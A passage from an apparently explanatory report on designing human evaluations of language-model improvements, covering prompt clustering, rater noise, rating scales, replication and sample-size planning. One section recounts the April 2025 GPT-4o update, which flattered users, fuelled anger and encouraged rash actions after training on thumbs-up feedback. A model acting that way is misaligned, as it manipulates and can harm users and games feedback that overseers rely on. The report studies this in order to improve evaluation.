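| All prompts | 35.3 / 7.3 | 58.0 / 14.0 | 60.7 / 22.0 | 51.3 / 14.4 |

The newly trained model was ahead in all nine combinations of assessor and prompt set, even though the assessors often disagreed about individual prompts (Fleiss' kappa was 0.18). But its margin depended heavily on the prompts. It was 73 percentage points on Team 1's prompts, 25 on Team 3's and 13 on Team 2's. The margin varied less between assessors, at 28, 44 and 39 points overall. The model's win rate varied more between assessors than its margin did, partly because the assessor who leads Team 1 judged that both answers had failed in 32% of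 cases, compared with about 6% for the other two.

The difference between Team 1's and Team 2's prompts is unlikely to be due to luck in drawing 50 prompts from a common pool. Even if three verdicts on a prompt gave no more information than one, the 61-point gap would have a standard error of only about 13 points.

The researchers would have reported an overwhelming success if they had used only Team 1's prompts, but a modest lead that was not significant (p = 0.076) if they had used only Team 2's. That p-value comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement, and a two-sided test would give about 0.15. A reader could reasonably have concluded from Team 2's 50 prompts that a year of expert work had made little difference.

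It isn't clear why the sets gave such different results. The other two assessors favoured the newly trained model on Team 1's prompts even more often than Team 1's lead did, so any generosity by the lead towards the team's own prompts doesn't seem to explain the difference. Similarity to the training material doesn't seem to explain it either, since by the researchers' measure Team 1's test prompts were slightly further from that material than the other teams' prompts. The training answers may be part of the reason. Team 1 wrote or edited nearly all of its answers by hand, while 47% of Team 2's came word for word from existing language models. The baseline may already have answered Team 2's kind of question in much the same way, leaving less room for improvement.

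Sencar and colleagues also compared the newly trained model with a version trained further on pairs of better and worse answers. On Team 1's prompts, which had shown the largest benefit from the expert examples, the two were practically level, with 30.7% of judgments favoring the further-trained version and 30.0% favoring the other. The further-trained version led by 26.7% to 19.3% on Team 2's prompts and by 26.7% to 13.3% on Team 3's.

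The results vary even more for single assessors. On Team 3's prompts, the lead of Team 2 preferred the version with the extra training in 46% of cases and the version without it in 10%. The lead of Team 1 judged the same answers and preferred the version with the extra training in 10% of cases and the other in 16%. These are the most extreme of the nine combinations of assessor and prompt set, but a study with one assessor and 50 prompts could have produced either. The paper describes the direction of the results as consistent across all three assessors, but in this comparison the lead of Team 1 slightly favoured the model without the extra training overall (10.7% against 10.0%).

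More prompts alone would not show why the assessors preferred the answers they did. The newly trained model's answers averaged 340 words and the baseline's 152, and the new model tended to win when its answer was longer. The framework asks for context and explanation, which take space, so the assessors may have been rewarding what the training was meant to teach. They may also have simply preferred longer answers.

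### Prompts that resemble one another

Sixty prompts provide less information if many of them are alike. A developer might write five wordings of each of 12 questions, or use five turns from each of 12 conversations. If the new version handles one wording badly, it will probably handle the others badly too. Statisticians call each group of related prompts a cluster.

A formula from survey research, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, shows how much precision clustering costs. If each cluster contains *n* prompts and ρ is the correlation between prompts in the same cluster, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

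design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

Suppose the 60 prompts in the running example form 12 clusters of five, and the version-by-prompt effects within a cluster have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the prompt term rises from 0.010 to 0.030, as if there were only 20 independent prompts. The standard error of the gain rises from 0.161 to 0.214, so the gain of 0.25 is only 1.2 standard errors from zero.

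Analysts don't need to know ρ, because they can calculate a clustered standard error directly from the ratings. They first average the raters' differences for each prompt and subtract the overall average gain. They then add up these deviations within each cluster, square each cluster's total, and add the squares:

clustered standard error = √(sum of squared cluster totals) / number of prompts

If all five prompts in a cluster score 0.5 points above average, their deviations add up to 2.5, and the square of that sum is 6.25. Squaring each deviation first and then adding the squares would give only 1.25. If some prompts in the cluster score above average and others below, the deviations partly cancel and the cluster adds little.

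Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three automated benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each text passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary one of 0.44. On MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in several languages, it was 1.62 percentage points, compared with 0.86. On the reading test RACE-H, the two were almost the same (0.51 and 0.46). These standard errors are for a single model's score. The difference between two versions' scores may be less strongly clustered, because a passage that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other.

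The same method can treat all judgments of the same prompt as a cluster. For the 300 differences in the running example, this gives a standard error of about 0.126, which is more accurate than the 0.090 from treating them as independent. It is still below 0.161 because it leaves out the variation between raters, who each judge all 60 prompts. A mixed model includes that variation, but it needs an extra term for topics or conversations if the prompts form clusters.

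The right choice of clusters depends mainly on how the developer collected the prompts. If the developer picked 12 conversations and took five turns from each, the conversations are the clusters. Clustered standard errors also need fairly many clusters. *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum, and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) likewise finds that the standard intervals fail on small clustered evaluations, and proposes a Bayesian model of the clusters instead.

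Three scholars wrote all the test prompts in Sencar and colleagues' study. If the claim is about the mix of prompts that these three write, a cautious 95% interval for the newly trained model's 37-point lead runs from about 26 to 48 points. If the claim is about prompts by experts in general, the study has only three results, which are leads of 73, 13 and 25 points on each scholar's prompts. A t-test on these gives a p-value of just under 0.2. The model's lead on all three sets is encouraging, but three scholars are too few to show how much the lead would vary with prompts by other experts.

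### What the prompts stand for

A developer who treats the prompts as a sample has to say what larger population of prompts they represent.

If the claim is about ordinary use, a random sample of real users' messages is the natural choice, provided the developer has permission to use them. Prompts that staff write themselves tend to reflect what the staff consider important. The mix of prompts also affects the result. Sencar and colleagues' overall win rate of 51.3% gives each team's prompts equal weight. If 80% of users' questions resembled Team 2's and 10% resembled each of the other sets, the same judgments would give a win rate of about 39%.

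Adversarial prompts, which people write to provoke bad answers, don't come from an obvious population. Another team of testers, or the same team a month later, might try different tricks. A study can support a claim about attempts like those it included if the developer describes who wrote them and how. As with OpenAI's sensitive conversations, adding more such prompts doesn't make the results evidence about ordinary use. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* draws a similar distinction for automated evaluations, where averaging within a design reduces random variation, but only averaging across designs reduces the effect of a fixed choice. If a developer cares about both ordinary and adversarial prompts, separate results are usually more informative than one average.

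Some developers use a fixed test set, with the same prompts for every new version. This makes successive results easier to compare, but whether the prompts are a fixed facet in the sense of generalizability theory depends on the claim being made from the results.

#### When prompts can count as fixed

Prompts are fixed if nobody intends to draw conclusions about any others. For example, a company might only need to know how well its model answers the 60 standard questions that appear as buttons in its app. The analyst can then leave out the variation between prompts when calculating the standard error, and the gain in the running example is 2.0 standard errors from zero instead of 1.6. A list of 60 situations from a company's safety policy is less clear-cut. The situations may be fixed, but users will describe them in their own words, so the wordings are still a sample.

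Even when the prompts are truly fixed, a study can leave out the whole prompt term only if its claim is also limited to these particular answers, because the two versions would answer the same 60 questions somewhat differently if asked again. If this variation makes up 0.20 of the prompt component, it adds 0.20/60 to the variance, and the gain is 1.8 standard errors from zero. Collecting several answers to each prompt would show how large the variation is.

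The narrower claim might be that other raters would also score the new version higher, on average, on these 60 questions. That may be enough for a developer checking for faults before a release, but it doesn't justify saying that the new version is better aligned, which is a claim about prompts nobody has tested. Developers should choose between the two claims before seeing the ratings, because afterwards they may be tempted to pick the one with the smaller p-value.

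Repeating the study to check the broader claim requires new prompts as well as new raters. A second study with the same 60 prompts would largely repeat any error that came from the first study's selection of prompts. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends a new but comparable set of materials, and often a larger one.

### Prompts that helped to shape the model

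All these calculations assume that the choice of prompts didn't favour either version. This assumption fails most plainly when the test prompts were also in the new version's training data. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a model that has memorised a particular question, which it calls an interaction between model and item. In a random sample of prompts, such interactions raise some scores and lower others. If the developer trained the new version on all 60 prompts, they all raise its scores and look like a general improvement. The standard error doesn't reflect this shared advantage, because it measures only how much the gain varies between prompts.

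A developer can also fit a model to the test prompts without training on them, by choosing the version that scores best on them. Suppose the developer makes ten candidate versions, none better than the old one, and tests them all with the same 60 prompts and five raters. If chance affects each version's average equally and independently, the best candidate will appear to have gained about 0.18 points on average. Anyone who sees only that candidate's results could easily mistake this for progress. Testing the chosen version again on new prompts, preferably with new raters, removes the advantage.

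Choosing prompts because the old version failed on them creates a similar bias. Suppose two versions are equally good, and each gives a bad answer to any prompt one time in five, by chance. Testers try 300 prompts on the old version, keep the 60 that drew bad answers, and compare those answers with the new version's. The new version will answer about 48 of the 60 well and seem far better, but the old version would do just as well if it answered them again. Collecting new answers from the old version doesn't fully solve the problem if that version has lasting weaknesses, because the test still concentrates on the prompts where there was most room to improve.

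Sencar and colleagues selected their training prompts in this way, keeping only those on which at least one of several models gave an unacceptable answer. They wrote the test prompts after finishing the training data, without trying them on the models first. No test prompt appeared word for word in the training data, but six were close rephrasings of training prompts. Leaving those six out would lower the newly trained model's win rate by at most two percentage points.

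The test prompts mostly covered the same topics as the training data, and the scholars who wrote and judged them had also developed the framework and supervised the training examples. The study is therefore good evidence that the training carried over to new questions of the kind these scholars ask, but it provides much less evidence about questions from other people or on other subjects.

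## Instructions, rating scales and repeat studies

Even developers who sample many prompts and raters usually collect all the ratings in one session, from one recruiting platform, with one set of instructions, one scale and one interface. Another developer could reasonably make any of these choices differently and might measure a different gain.

### What a single set of conditions costs

Suppose the gain varies between equally sensible wordings of the instructions, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 points. This is a variance component of 0.02, less than 1% of the variance of a single difference. But the study has only one set of instructions, so the whole component enters the variance of the average:

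0.010 (prompts) + 0.010 (raters) + 0.006 (residual) + 0.020 (instructions) = 0.046

The standard error rises from 0.161 to 0.214, so the gain of 0.25 is 1.2 standard errors from zero instead of 1.6. Larger samples of prompts and raters shrink the first three terms but not the fourth.

| Design | Paired ratings | Instructions term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 prompts, 5 raters, one wording | 300 | 0.020 | 0.214 |
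| 600 prompts, 50 raters, one wording | 30,000 | 0.020 | 0.149 |
| 60 prompts, 5 raters, a different wording for each rater | 300 | 0.004 | 0.173 |

With 100 times as many ratings, the standard error is still 0.149. An analyst who did not account for the instructions would report 0.045 for that study and be far too confident.

Giving each rater a different wording of the question takes almost no extra work. The variation between wordings then becomes part of the variation between raters, so the usual calculation includes it. This makes sense only if all the wordings are equally acceptable, which they aren't if a company's policy prescribes the exact question.

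The 0.02 is invented, like the other components, and the real value could be much larger or close to zero. It will also differ between conditions. For example, raters from one recruiting platform may share habits that raters from another don't, while a small change to the interface may have no effect.

Each version also answers every prompt under a single set of conditions. Random variation in the one answer to each prompt averages out over many prompts, but the effect of those shared conditions does not. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows how much such conditions can matter. Participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, both from the same model, which could see notes about the participant for only one of them. The researchers told the model to use the notes sparingly, normally or as much as possible.

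| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with notes | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use notes sparingly | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use notes normally | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use notes as much as possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

A study that used only the first instruction would have found a slight benefit from the notes, while one that used only the third would have found clear harm. The difference between the first two rows is small enough to be due to chance. The choice of model mattered even more. With the normal instruction, the answers with notes led by about 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and trailed by about 29 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

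### Questions and scales

The participants in that study chose the answer they would prefer to receive, and the instructions didn't suggest that a more personal answer was better. If the researchers had asked which answer was better tailored to the reader, the answers with notes would probably have been chosen more often.

When raters of alignment are told only to choose the better answer, they must decide for themselves how to judge length and style. They often disagree about length, and some may take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy. A developer who suspects such an effect could give half the raters instructions that explicitly mention length and accuracy, then compare the gain in ratings between the two groups.

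Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds so that raters can ask questions before the real task. They also recommend keeping tasks short, because tired raters make more mistakes, and warn against rules so rigid that raters stop using their own understanding of a concept.

#### The range of the scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had the same 12 graduate students rate 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students used the scales in random order, with about a week or more between sessions. They could give fractional scores on all three, so only the range of numbers changed. The table shows the reliability (ICC) of the 12 students' average rating.

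| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.978 | 0.951 | 0.976 |
| Toxicity of comments | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.942 |
| Moral choices | 0.949 | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| Truthfulness of answers | 0.881 | 0.834 | 0.826 |
| Answers to general requests | 0.899 | 0.895 | 0.862 |
| Summaries | 0.930 | 0.943 | 0.963 |
| All 150 items | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 |

The range of the rating scale makes little difference for a panel of 12. It matters somewhat more for a single rater, whose reliability over all the items, calculated with the Spearman-Brown formula, is about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 on the three scales. The drop on the 0–10 scale comes almost entirely from the six men, whose reliability as a group fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836, while the women's stayed at 0.93. With so few raters, the drop may have more to do with those particular men than with the scale.

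Li and colleagues cite earlier research that found raters were more consistent on fine-grained scales than on coarse ones. Their own results don't contradict this, since a 0–5 scale that allows fractions isn't coarse. The results also don't show whether the choice of scale would change the measured gain between two model versions. The 150 items differ so much that a panel can rank them reliably on any of the three scales and still miss a small difference between two similar answers.

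#### Scores or choices

Scoring answers and choosing between them can lead to opposite conclusions, even if the raters' opinions are the same. Suppose the new version's answer is one point better on 60% of prompts, four points worse on 20%, and equally good on the rest. The new version wins by 60% to 20% if raters choose between the answers, but its average is 0.2 points lower than the old version's if they score them. The choices are a good guide to how many users would notice an improvement, but they don't show that some answers became much worse.

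Scores are also less useful when most answers are good, because a rater who would give both answers a 7 out of 7 can't record a slight preference for one of them. Asking raters which answer is better, and whether it is "slightly better" or "much better", partly avoids both problems, although raters may not agree on what counts as "much".

### The same rater on another day

Ten of the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs of answers again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. This rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Stronger preferences would be expected to be more consistent, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

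A 68% match is better than it may sound, because raters could also call the answers "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change. Still, two different raters agree about as often in many of the preference studies described earlier, so some of the apparent disagreement between raters probably comes from each rater's own indecision.

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) allows a rough estimate of how much labels vary between annotators and how much each annotator's labels change over time. Annotators labelled social influence techniques in the same texts before and after a long period of similar work. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.32 between different annotators and 0.44 between each annotator's earlier and later labels. If these figures are read loosely as shares of variance, about 32% of the variation was common to all the annotators, 12% was each person's stable view,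 and 56% changed from one occasion to the next. Some of the change may have been learning, since the annotators had practised a great deal in between. Experts were more consistent with themselves (0.51) than non-experts were (0.39).

If the residual of 1.80 in the running example splits in the same proportions, about 0.32 of it is stable disagreement and 1.48 is noise. Having all five raters repeat all their judgments would then remove a good part of the noise, but it would lower the standard error only from 0.161 to 0.153, because noise is a small part of the error.

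Some judgments are much steadier. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) judged how similar two answers were, and their ratings were highly stable when the same pair came up again in reversed order. Judgments of similarity may depend less on a rater's mood than preferences do.

A rater's standards can also shift between sessions. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of a rhetorical device in research papers, including whether each was annoying. On 80 hidden repeats, one annotator kept their label 61 times and the other 67 times. One of them labelled two batches on different days and found 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, while the rate stayed flat within each batch.

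The examples were in random order, so the shift affected all groups of papers about equally. If the first batch had held only the old version's answers and the second only the new version's, the rate would have nearly doubled even if the answers were equally annoying. In the running example, raters see both versions' answers together, which gives similar protection. A developer who compares new ratings with last year's ratings of the old version doesn't have that protection, even if the same people do the rating.

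### Repeating published evaluations

The most direct way to find out whether a human evaluation would give the same result again is to repeat it, but this has proved surprisingly difficult. As part of the ReproHum project, Belz, Thomson and colleagues looked for published human evaluations of language technology that partner laboratories could repeat (*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, 2023).

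Researchers searched papers from a leading conference and a journal between 2018 and 2022, and found 177 candidates for repeat studies. They set aside 61 as unsuitable, for instance because the study needed doctors as raters or because paying the raters would have cost more than $2,000. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 papers contained enough public information for someone else to repeat the study. In 59 of the 116, even the number of participants was unclear.

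The team then wrote to the authors about all 116 papers and received replies for 39%. Many who replied couldn't help, most often because they had left the position, usually a graduate student one, and nobody had kept the files. Others worked for companies that would not release the information. After several rounds of questions, the team had a full description of 20 experiments from 15 of the papers (13%).

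Belz and colleagues chose six of these experiments to repeat, and found flaws, errors or bugs in five. Some were serious enough to make the original conclusions unreliable. They did not name the papers because they wanted to show how common such problems were without damaging anyone's reputation.

Many of the missing details concerned rating conditions. Even after long correspondence, the team sometimes didn't know what instructions the participants had read or whether the items had appeared in random order. Of the 28 experiments they examined closely, none included a training session, only one included practice, and half had five or fewer raters.

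These evaluations covered tasks such as summarisation and dialogue, and most predate the current generation of chatbots. Today's alignment studies may keep better records, but Mei and colleagues, who reviewed papers from 2024 and 2025, conclude that frameworks for reporting human evaluations have not fully solved the underlying problems.

#### How close a repeat should come

ReproHum changed its plan after these findings. The team decided to correct and standardise each study, have it repeated twice, and compare the two new results with each other. This is a fairer test of the evaluation method, but it no longer shows whether the original result was right. Belz and colleagues note that earlier repeats of a single study had sometimes produced very different results.

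Several teams have also each repeated a published human evaluation through the ReproNLP shared tasks. A common measure of how closely the results agree is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the repeated scores as a percentage of their mean. With the usual correction for small samples, the coefficient for two studies is almost exactly the difference between their scores divided by the average of the two.

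A low coefficient can be misleading if the claim is about an improvement. Suppose a repeat of the running example gives these averages:

| | First study | Repeat | Gap as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 5.00 | 4.90 | 2% |
| Old version | 4.75 | 4.85 | 2% |
| Gain | 0.25 | 0.05 | 133% |

Both versions' scores are within 2% of the originals, but the improvement between versions is only a fifth of its original size. A developer should therefore compare the improvements as well as the scores.

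The result of a small study can also fail to repeat even when the improvement is real. If the true gain is 0.25 points and the standard error is 0.214, a repeat with new prompts, new raters and newly worded instructions has about a 12% chance of favouring the old version and only about a 21% chance of showing a statistically significant gain for the new one. One disappointing repeat is therefore weak evidence against the original claim, and it would be better to combine the two studies than to declare the first refuted.

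If the second study keeps the original instructions, any effect they have will appear in both results, and a close match will seem more reassuring than it should. ReproHum originally planned to address this by making the conditions less similar in each round. Belz and colleagues considered, for example, replacing a 7-point scale with a 5-point one. A developer likewise learns more from a repeat under somewhat different conditions than from an exact copy, provided the claim is meant to cover the new conditions.

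### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An evaluation can give consistent results under all these conditions and still miss the behaviour that matters. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

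OpenAI reviewed such updates by running them on prepared test questions, having internal experts talk to them at length, and checking their safety, mainly against malicious users but also in high-stakes conversations such as those about suicide. It then gave each update to a small share of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they used the product.

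The prepared tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it and no test before release measured it. OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the update because of the positive signals from users.

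OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which the company considered a possible risk to users' mental health. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

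More users in the trial would have made the favourable result more precise without revealing the problem. People may well enjoy an answer that agrees with them, and their ratings would then consistently measure how much they liked it. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Most studies also hold the timing of ratings constant, and a rating given straight after an answer can't show what months of such answers do to someone.

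The user trial was also less independent of the model's training than it seemed. The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The trial then relied partly on the same kind of ratings. A model trained to get thumbs-ups is likely to do well in a test that counts them, whether or not it has improved in other ways. Developers run the same risk if they train a model on preference judgments and then ask similar raters the same question to show that it is better aligned.

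OpenAI now gives experts' impressions more weight, and says it will hold back a release over behaviour problems even if the user trial looks good. But its account doesn't establish that developers should trust these impressions over measurements, because it gives no figures for the user trial or for how many testers had doubts. OpenAI also doesn't say how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be harmless. If they have doubts about most updates, those doubts alone are not much of a warning.

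Developers can make a vague concern more useful by turning it into a test. OpenAI said it would add evaluations of sycophancy to its release process. In the running example, the developer could write prompts in which the user is plainly wrong or is about to do something rash, and ask raters whether each answer contains a correction or warning. Sixty such prompts might reveal a problem that did not show up in thousands of general preference ratings.

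## How many prompts and raters a claim of improvement needs

A study is large enough when the people who rely on it can accept how often it will be wrong. It may show a significant improvement when the new version is no better, or miss a real improvement. A claim is decision-grade if the developer states the probability of each mistake and both are low enough for the decision that depends on the claim.

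Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of finding a significant difference between two equally good versions, and a 20% chance of missing a real difference of the size they planned for (80% power). These figures don't suit every decision. A developer choosing between two ways of greeting users can tolerate more mistakes than one about to replace the model that answers people in a crisis.

A study's chance of missing an improvement can be stated only for an improvement of a given size, since any study is likely to miss a tiny one. Matheson (2019), in *We need to talk about reliability*, an article on planning brain-imaging studies, recommends planning for the smallest effect of interest. Planning for the effect an earlier study found is riskier, because that estimate may be far off.

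Suppose 0.25 points is the smallest gain worth having in the running example. With a standard error of 0.161, an observed gain must be about 0.32 or more to be significant. If the true gain is 0.25, only about 34% of such studies will reach that threshold, so a study of this size is too small for most decisions.

### Thresholds for reliability and agreement

Many researchers report a coefficient instead of error rates and compare it with a conventional threshold. The best-known thresholds for reliability come from the psychologist Jum Nunnally. In Matheson's summary, .70 is the lowest acceptable reliability in basic research and .80 is adequate, while important decisions based on test scores need at least .90 and preferably .95. For agreement between raters, Klaus Krippendorff, who developed the alpha coefficient, recommends requiring an alpha of at least .80 and drawing only tentative conclusions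 when alpha is between .667 and .80.

Few of the preference and safety ratings described so far would meet Nunnally's thresholds, but the higher thresholds are meant for decisions about individuals. Even at a reliability of .90, the standard error of one person's score is almost a third of the standard deviation of all scores, which could easily put a candidate on the wrong side of a pass mark. A developer comparing two model versions wants an average over many prompts, so errors on single prompts matter much less.

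Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, argues that the usual reliability thresholds of .70 and .80 have no good justification when researchers compare group averages. Suppose two groups truly differ by 0.8 standard deviations. To detect this with 80% power in a one-sided test, a researcher needs 42 people if the measure is perfectly reliable and 388 if its reliability is .10. Enough extra people can therefore make up for low reliability, as can extra prompts in an alignment study.

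A coefficient is also higher when the models in the study differ more. Matheson gives the example of a bathroom scale, which can tell a brick from a feather but can't measure slight differences between bricks.

The standard error of the gain avoids this problem because, together with a significance level, it determines the chance of missing a gain of any given size.

### How many judgments a preference test needs

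Suppose raters choose between answers from the old and new versions, and the new version's true win rate is ½ + δ, where δ is the preference margin. A true win rate of 60% means δ is 0.10. With *n* independent judgments, the standard error of the observed win rate is close to 0.5/√*n*.

For a significant result, the observed margin must be at least *z*₁ standard errors, where *z*₁ is 1.96 at the 5% level. If the true margin were exactly that large, the observed margin would fall short about half the time. To succeed more often, the true margin must be larger by a further *z*₂ standard errors, where *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. So:

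δ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂) × 0.5/√*n*

Solving for *n* gives the sample size:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)²/(4δ²)

This is about 1.96/δ² for 80% power and 2.63/δ² for 90%.

| True win rate | Preference margin | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 | 49 | 66 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 196 | 263 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 545 | 730 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 785 | 1,051 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 4,906 | 6,567 |

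Wilson Lee's *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (January 2026) applies this formula to existing preference data. On Chatbot Arena, six of the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes had a margin of 0.10 or less. Detecting the median margin among those six with 90% power would take about 500 judgments. On MT-Bench, three of 15 pairs were that close, and detecting their median margin would take almost 1,900. On BigCodeArena, where people can run the code that the models write, 27 of 66 pairs were near-ties.

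Most comparisons were much easier. The median Arena pair had a margin of 0.32, which 26 judgments can detect. But these pairs include strong models matched against weak ones, so a developer comparing successive versions of a model should expect a smaller margin, which takes more judgments to detect.

#### Why the formula is a best case

The formula counts only decisive judgments. In the Arena data, ties made up a median of 11% of votes across all pairs and 21% among the nearly tied pairs. At 21%, a developer who needs 730 decisive judgments must collect about 920 votes.

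Ties increase the number of judgments a study needs. When Sencar and colleagues compared their two trained models, the assessors stated a preference in only 49% of judgments, and chose the further-trained model in 57% of those. If the true rate were 57%, a study would need about 500 decisive judgments for 90% power, or just over 1,000 judgments including ties. The researchers had 450, three for each of 150 prompts.

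The formula also assumes that the judgments are independent. It works well for 730 prompts each judged by a different person, but not for 146 prompts each judged by the same five people, although both produce 730 judgments.

Wilson Lee checked this assumption by calculating standard errors that allow for correlation between judgments of the same prompt. These were almost identical to the ordinary standard errors, and Lee concluded that the correlation is negligible. However, more than 99.9% of the Arena prompts had only one judgment for a given pair of models, so the two standard errors would have been almost identical whether or not judgments of the same prompt are correlated.

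Because the Arena data has only one vote per prompt, it also can't separate variation between prompts from noise in single votes. Every prompt looks like a unanimous win or loss, and all the noise counts as variation between prompts. The paper reports that variance between prompts is about 1.5 times as large on Arena as on MT-Bench, and suggests that carefully chosen prompts make differences easier to detect. The comparison is weak evidence for this, though it may be true.

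If all the judgments in a study are even slightly correlated with one another, as they might be when every rater works from the same instructions, adding more judgments may never make the study large enough to detect a small improvement. With a correlation of 0.001, no number of judgments carries more information than 1,000 independent ones, and detecting a 55% win rate with 90% power takes 1,051.

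#### Shortcuts that rarely work

Testing a few prompts of each type and then concentrating on the types that show the clearest difference would save a developer little money if all types are about equally informative. Wilson Lee proves that, in that case, no such scheme does substantially better than giving each type its normal share of the judgments. When Lee replayed existing data this way, average power rose only from 6.7% to 8.1% on MT-Bench and did not rise on Arena. Concentrating on some types would also narrow the claim of improvement to those types.

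The paper recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate the margin before planning the main study. A pilot of that size can show whether a difference is very large, but it estimates small differences poorly. If the new version wins 56% of 50 judgments, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 70%. For 90% power, the main study would need 66 judgments if the true win rate were 70%, but more than 6,500 if it were 52%. It is safer to plan around the smallest margin that matters, which a developer can choose without any data.

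### A plan for the running example

The same reasoning applies to ratings on a scale, except that the standard error comes from the variance components. To detect a gain of 0.25 points with 80% power, the standard error must be at most 0.25/(1.96 + 0.84), or 0.089, so the variance of the average gain must be at most about 0.008.

With the same invented components as before, a study with only five raters or only 60 prompts cannot achieve this, because the rater and prompt terms are each 0.010 at those sizes. No number of ratings can make the study precise enough unless it has at least seven raters and 76 prompts.

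The table compares some possible designs. In the sparse designs, the raters share the work equally, and each rater still sees both versions' answers to each prompt they rate.

| Design | Prompts | Raters | Ratings per prompt | Rated pairs | Standard error | Power for a gain of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 60 | 5 | 5 | 300 | 0.161 | 34% |
| Same number of ratings, spread out | 300 | 25 | 1 | 300 | 0.100 | 71% |
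| Larger crossed design | 150 | 20 | 20 | 3,000 | 0.084 | 84% |
| Sparse, two ratings each | 240 | 40 | 2 | 480 | 0.087 | 82% |
| Sparse, one rating each | 480 | 40 | 1 | 480 | 0.079 | 89% |

Spreading the same 300 ratings over more prompts and raters doubles the power. The larger crossed design reaches the target, but needs more than six times as many ratings as the sparse designs. Most of those ratings go to reducing the residual term, which is already the smallest of the three.

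Sparse designs require work that the table doesn't show. The developer must find 480 suitable prompts and recruit and train 40 raters, each of whom judges only 12 pairs. If the smallest gain that matters were 0.15 points instead of 0.25, reaching 80% power would take about 1,000 prompts and 100 raters, with one rating per prompt.

None of these designs allows for variation between instructions. If the variance between wordings is 0.02, as in the earlier example, a study with only one wording can't get its standard error below 0.141. For automated judges, Kishore recommends preparing six to ten wordings and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent. Ten wordings shared among the 40 raters would give the 480-prompt design a standard error of 0.091 and 79% power, just short of the target.

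A large study of synthetic speech gives a rough point of comparison from real data. For *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected more than 120,000 comparisons of seven systems from over 1,900 speakers of Indian languages. When they drew smaller samples, the ranking closely matched the full one with about 100 to 200 raters and 500 to 1,000 sentences, depending on how many systems they compared. The systems differed widely, with win rates from 19% to 70%, so comparing successive versions of one model could well take more raters and sentences. Even with all the data, the second and third systems were statistically tied, at overall win rates of 57% and 56%, though few developers would need to settle a difference that small.

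#### Why the pilot should be crossed

To choose between these designs, a developer needs rough estimates of the variance components. A sparse study with one rating per prompt can't separate the prompt component from the residual and gives only their sum, here 2.40. If the two values were swapped, with 1.80 for prompts and 0.60 for the residual, the 480-prompt design would have the same standard error, but the standard error of the design with 240 prompts and two ratings each would rise from 0.087 to 0.100 and miss the target.

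A small crossed pilot, in which several raters judge the same prompts, separates the two components. The running example, with 60 prompts and five raters, would make a reasonable pilot. A developer could use its ratings to plan a larger study, without treating its estimated gain as the result.

A pilot of this size still gives only an imprecise estimate of how much raters differ. The confidence interval for the rater component in the running example ran from 0 to 0.63. If the true value is 0.20 rather than 0.05, the 480-prompt design has 71% power instead of 89%. Dividing the same 480 ratings among 80 raters would raise the power to 82%, so it seems wise to recruit more raters than the pilot suggests. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* advises treating a pilot as a diagnostic tool rather than a mechanical rule, because the pilot's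 recommendations depend on which prompts and judges it included.

### One rating per prompt or more than ten

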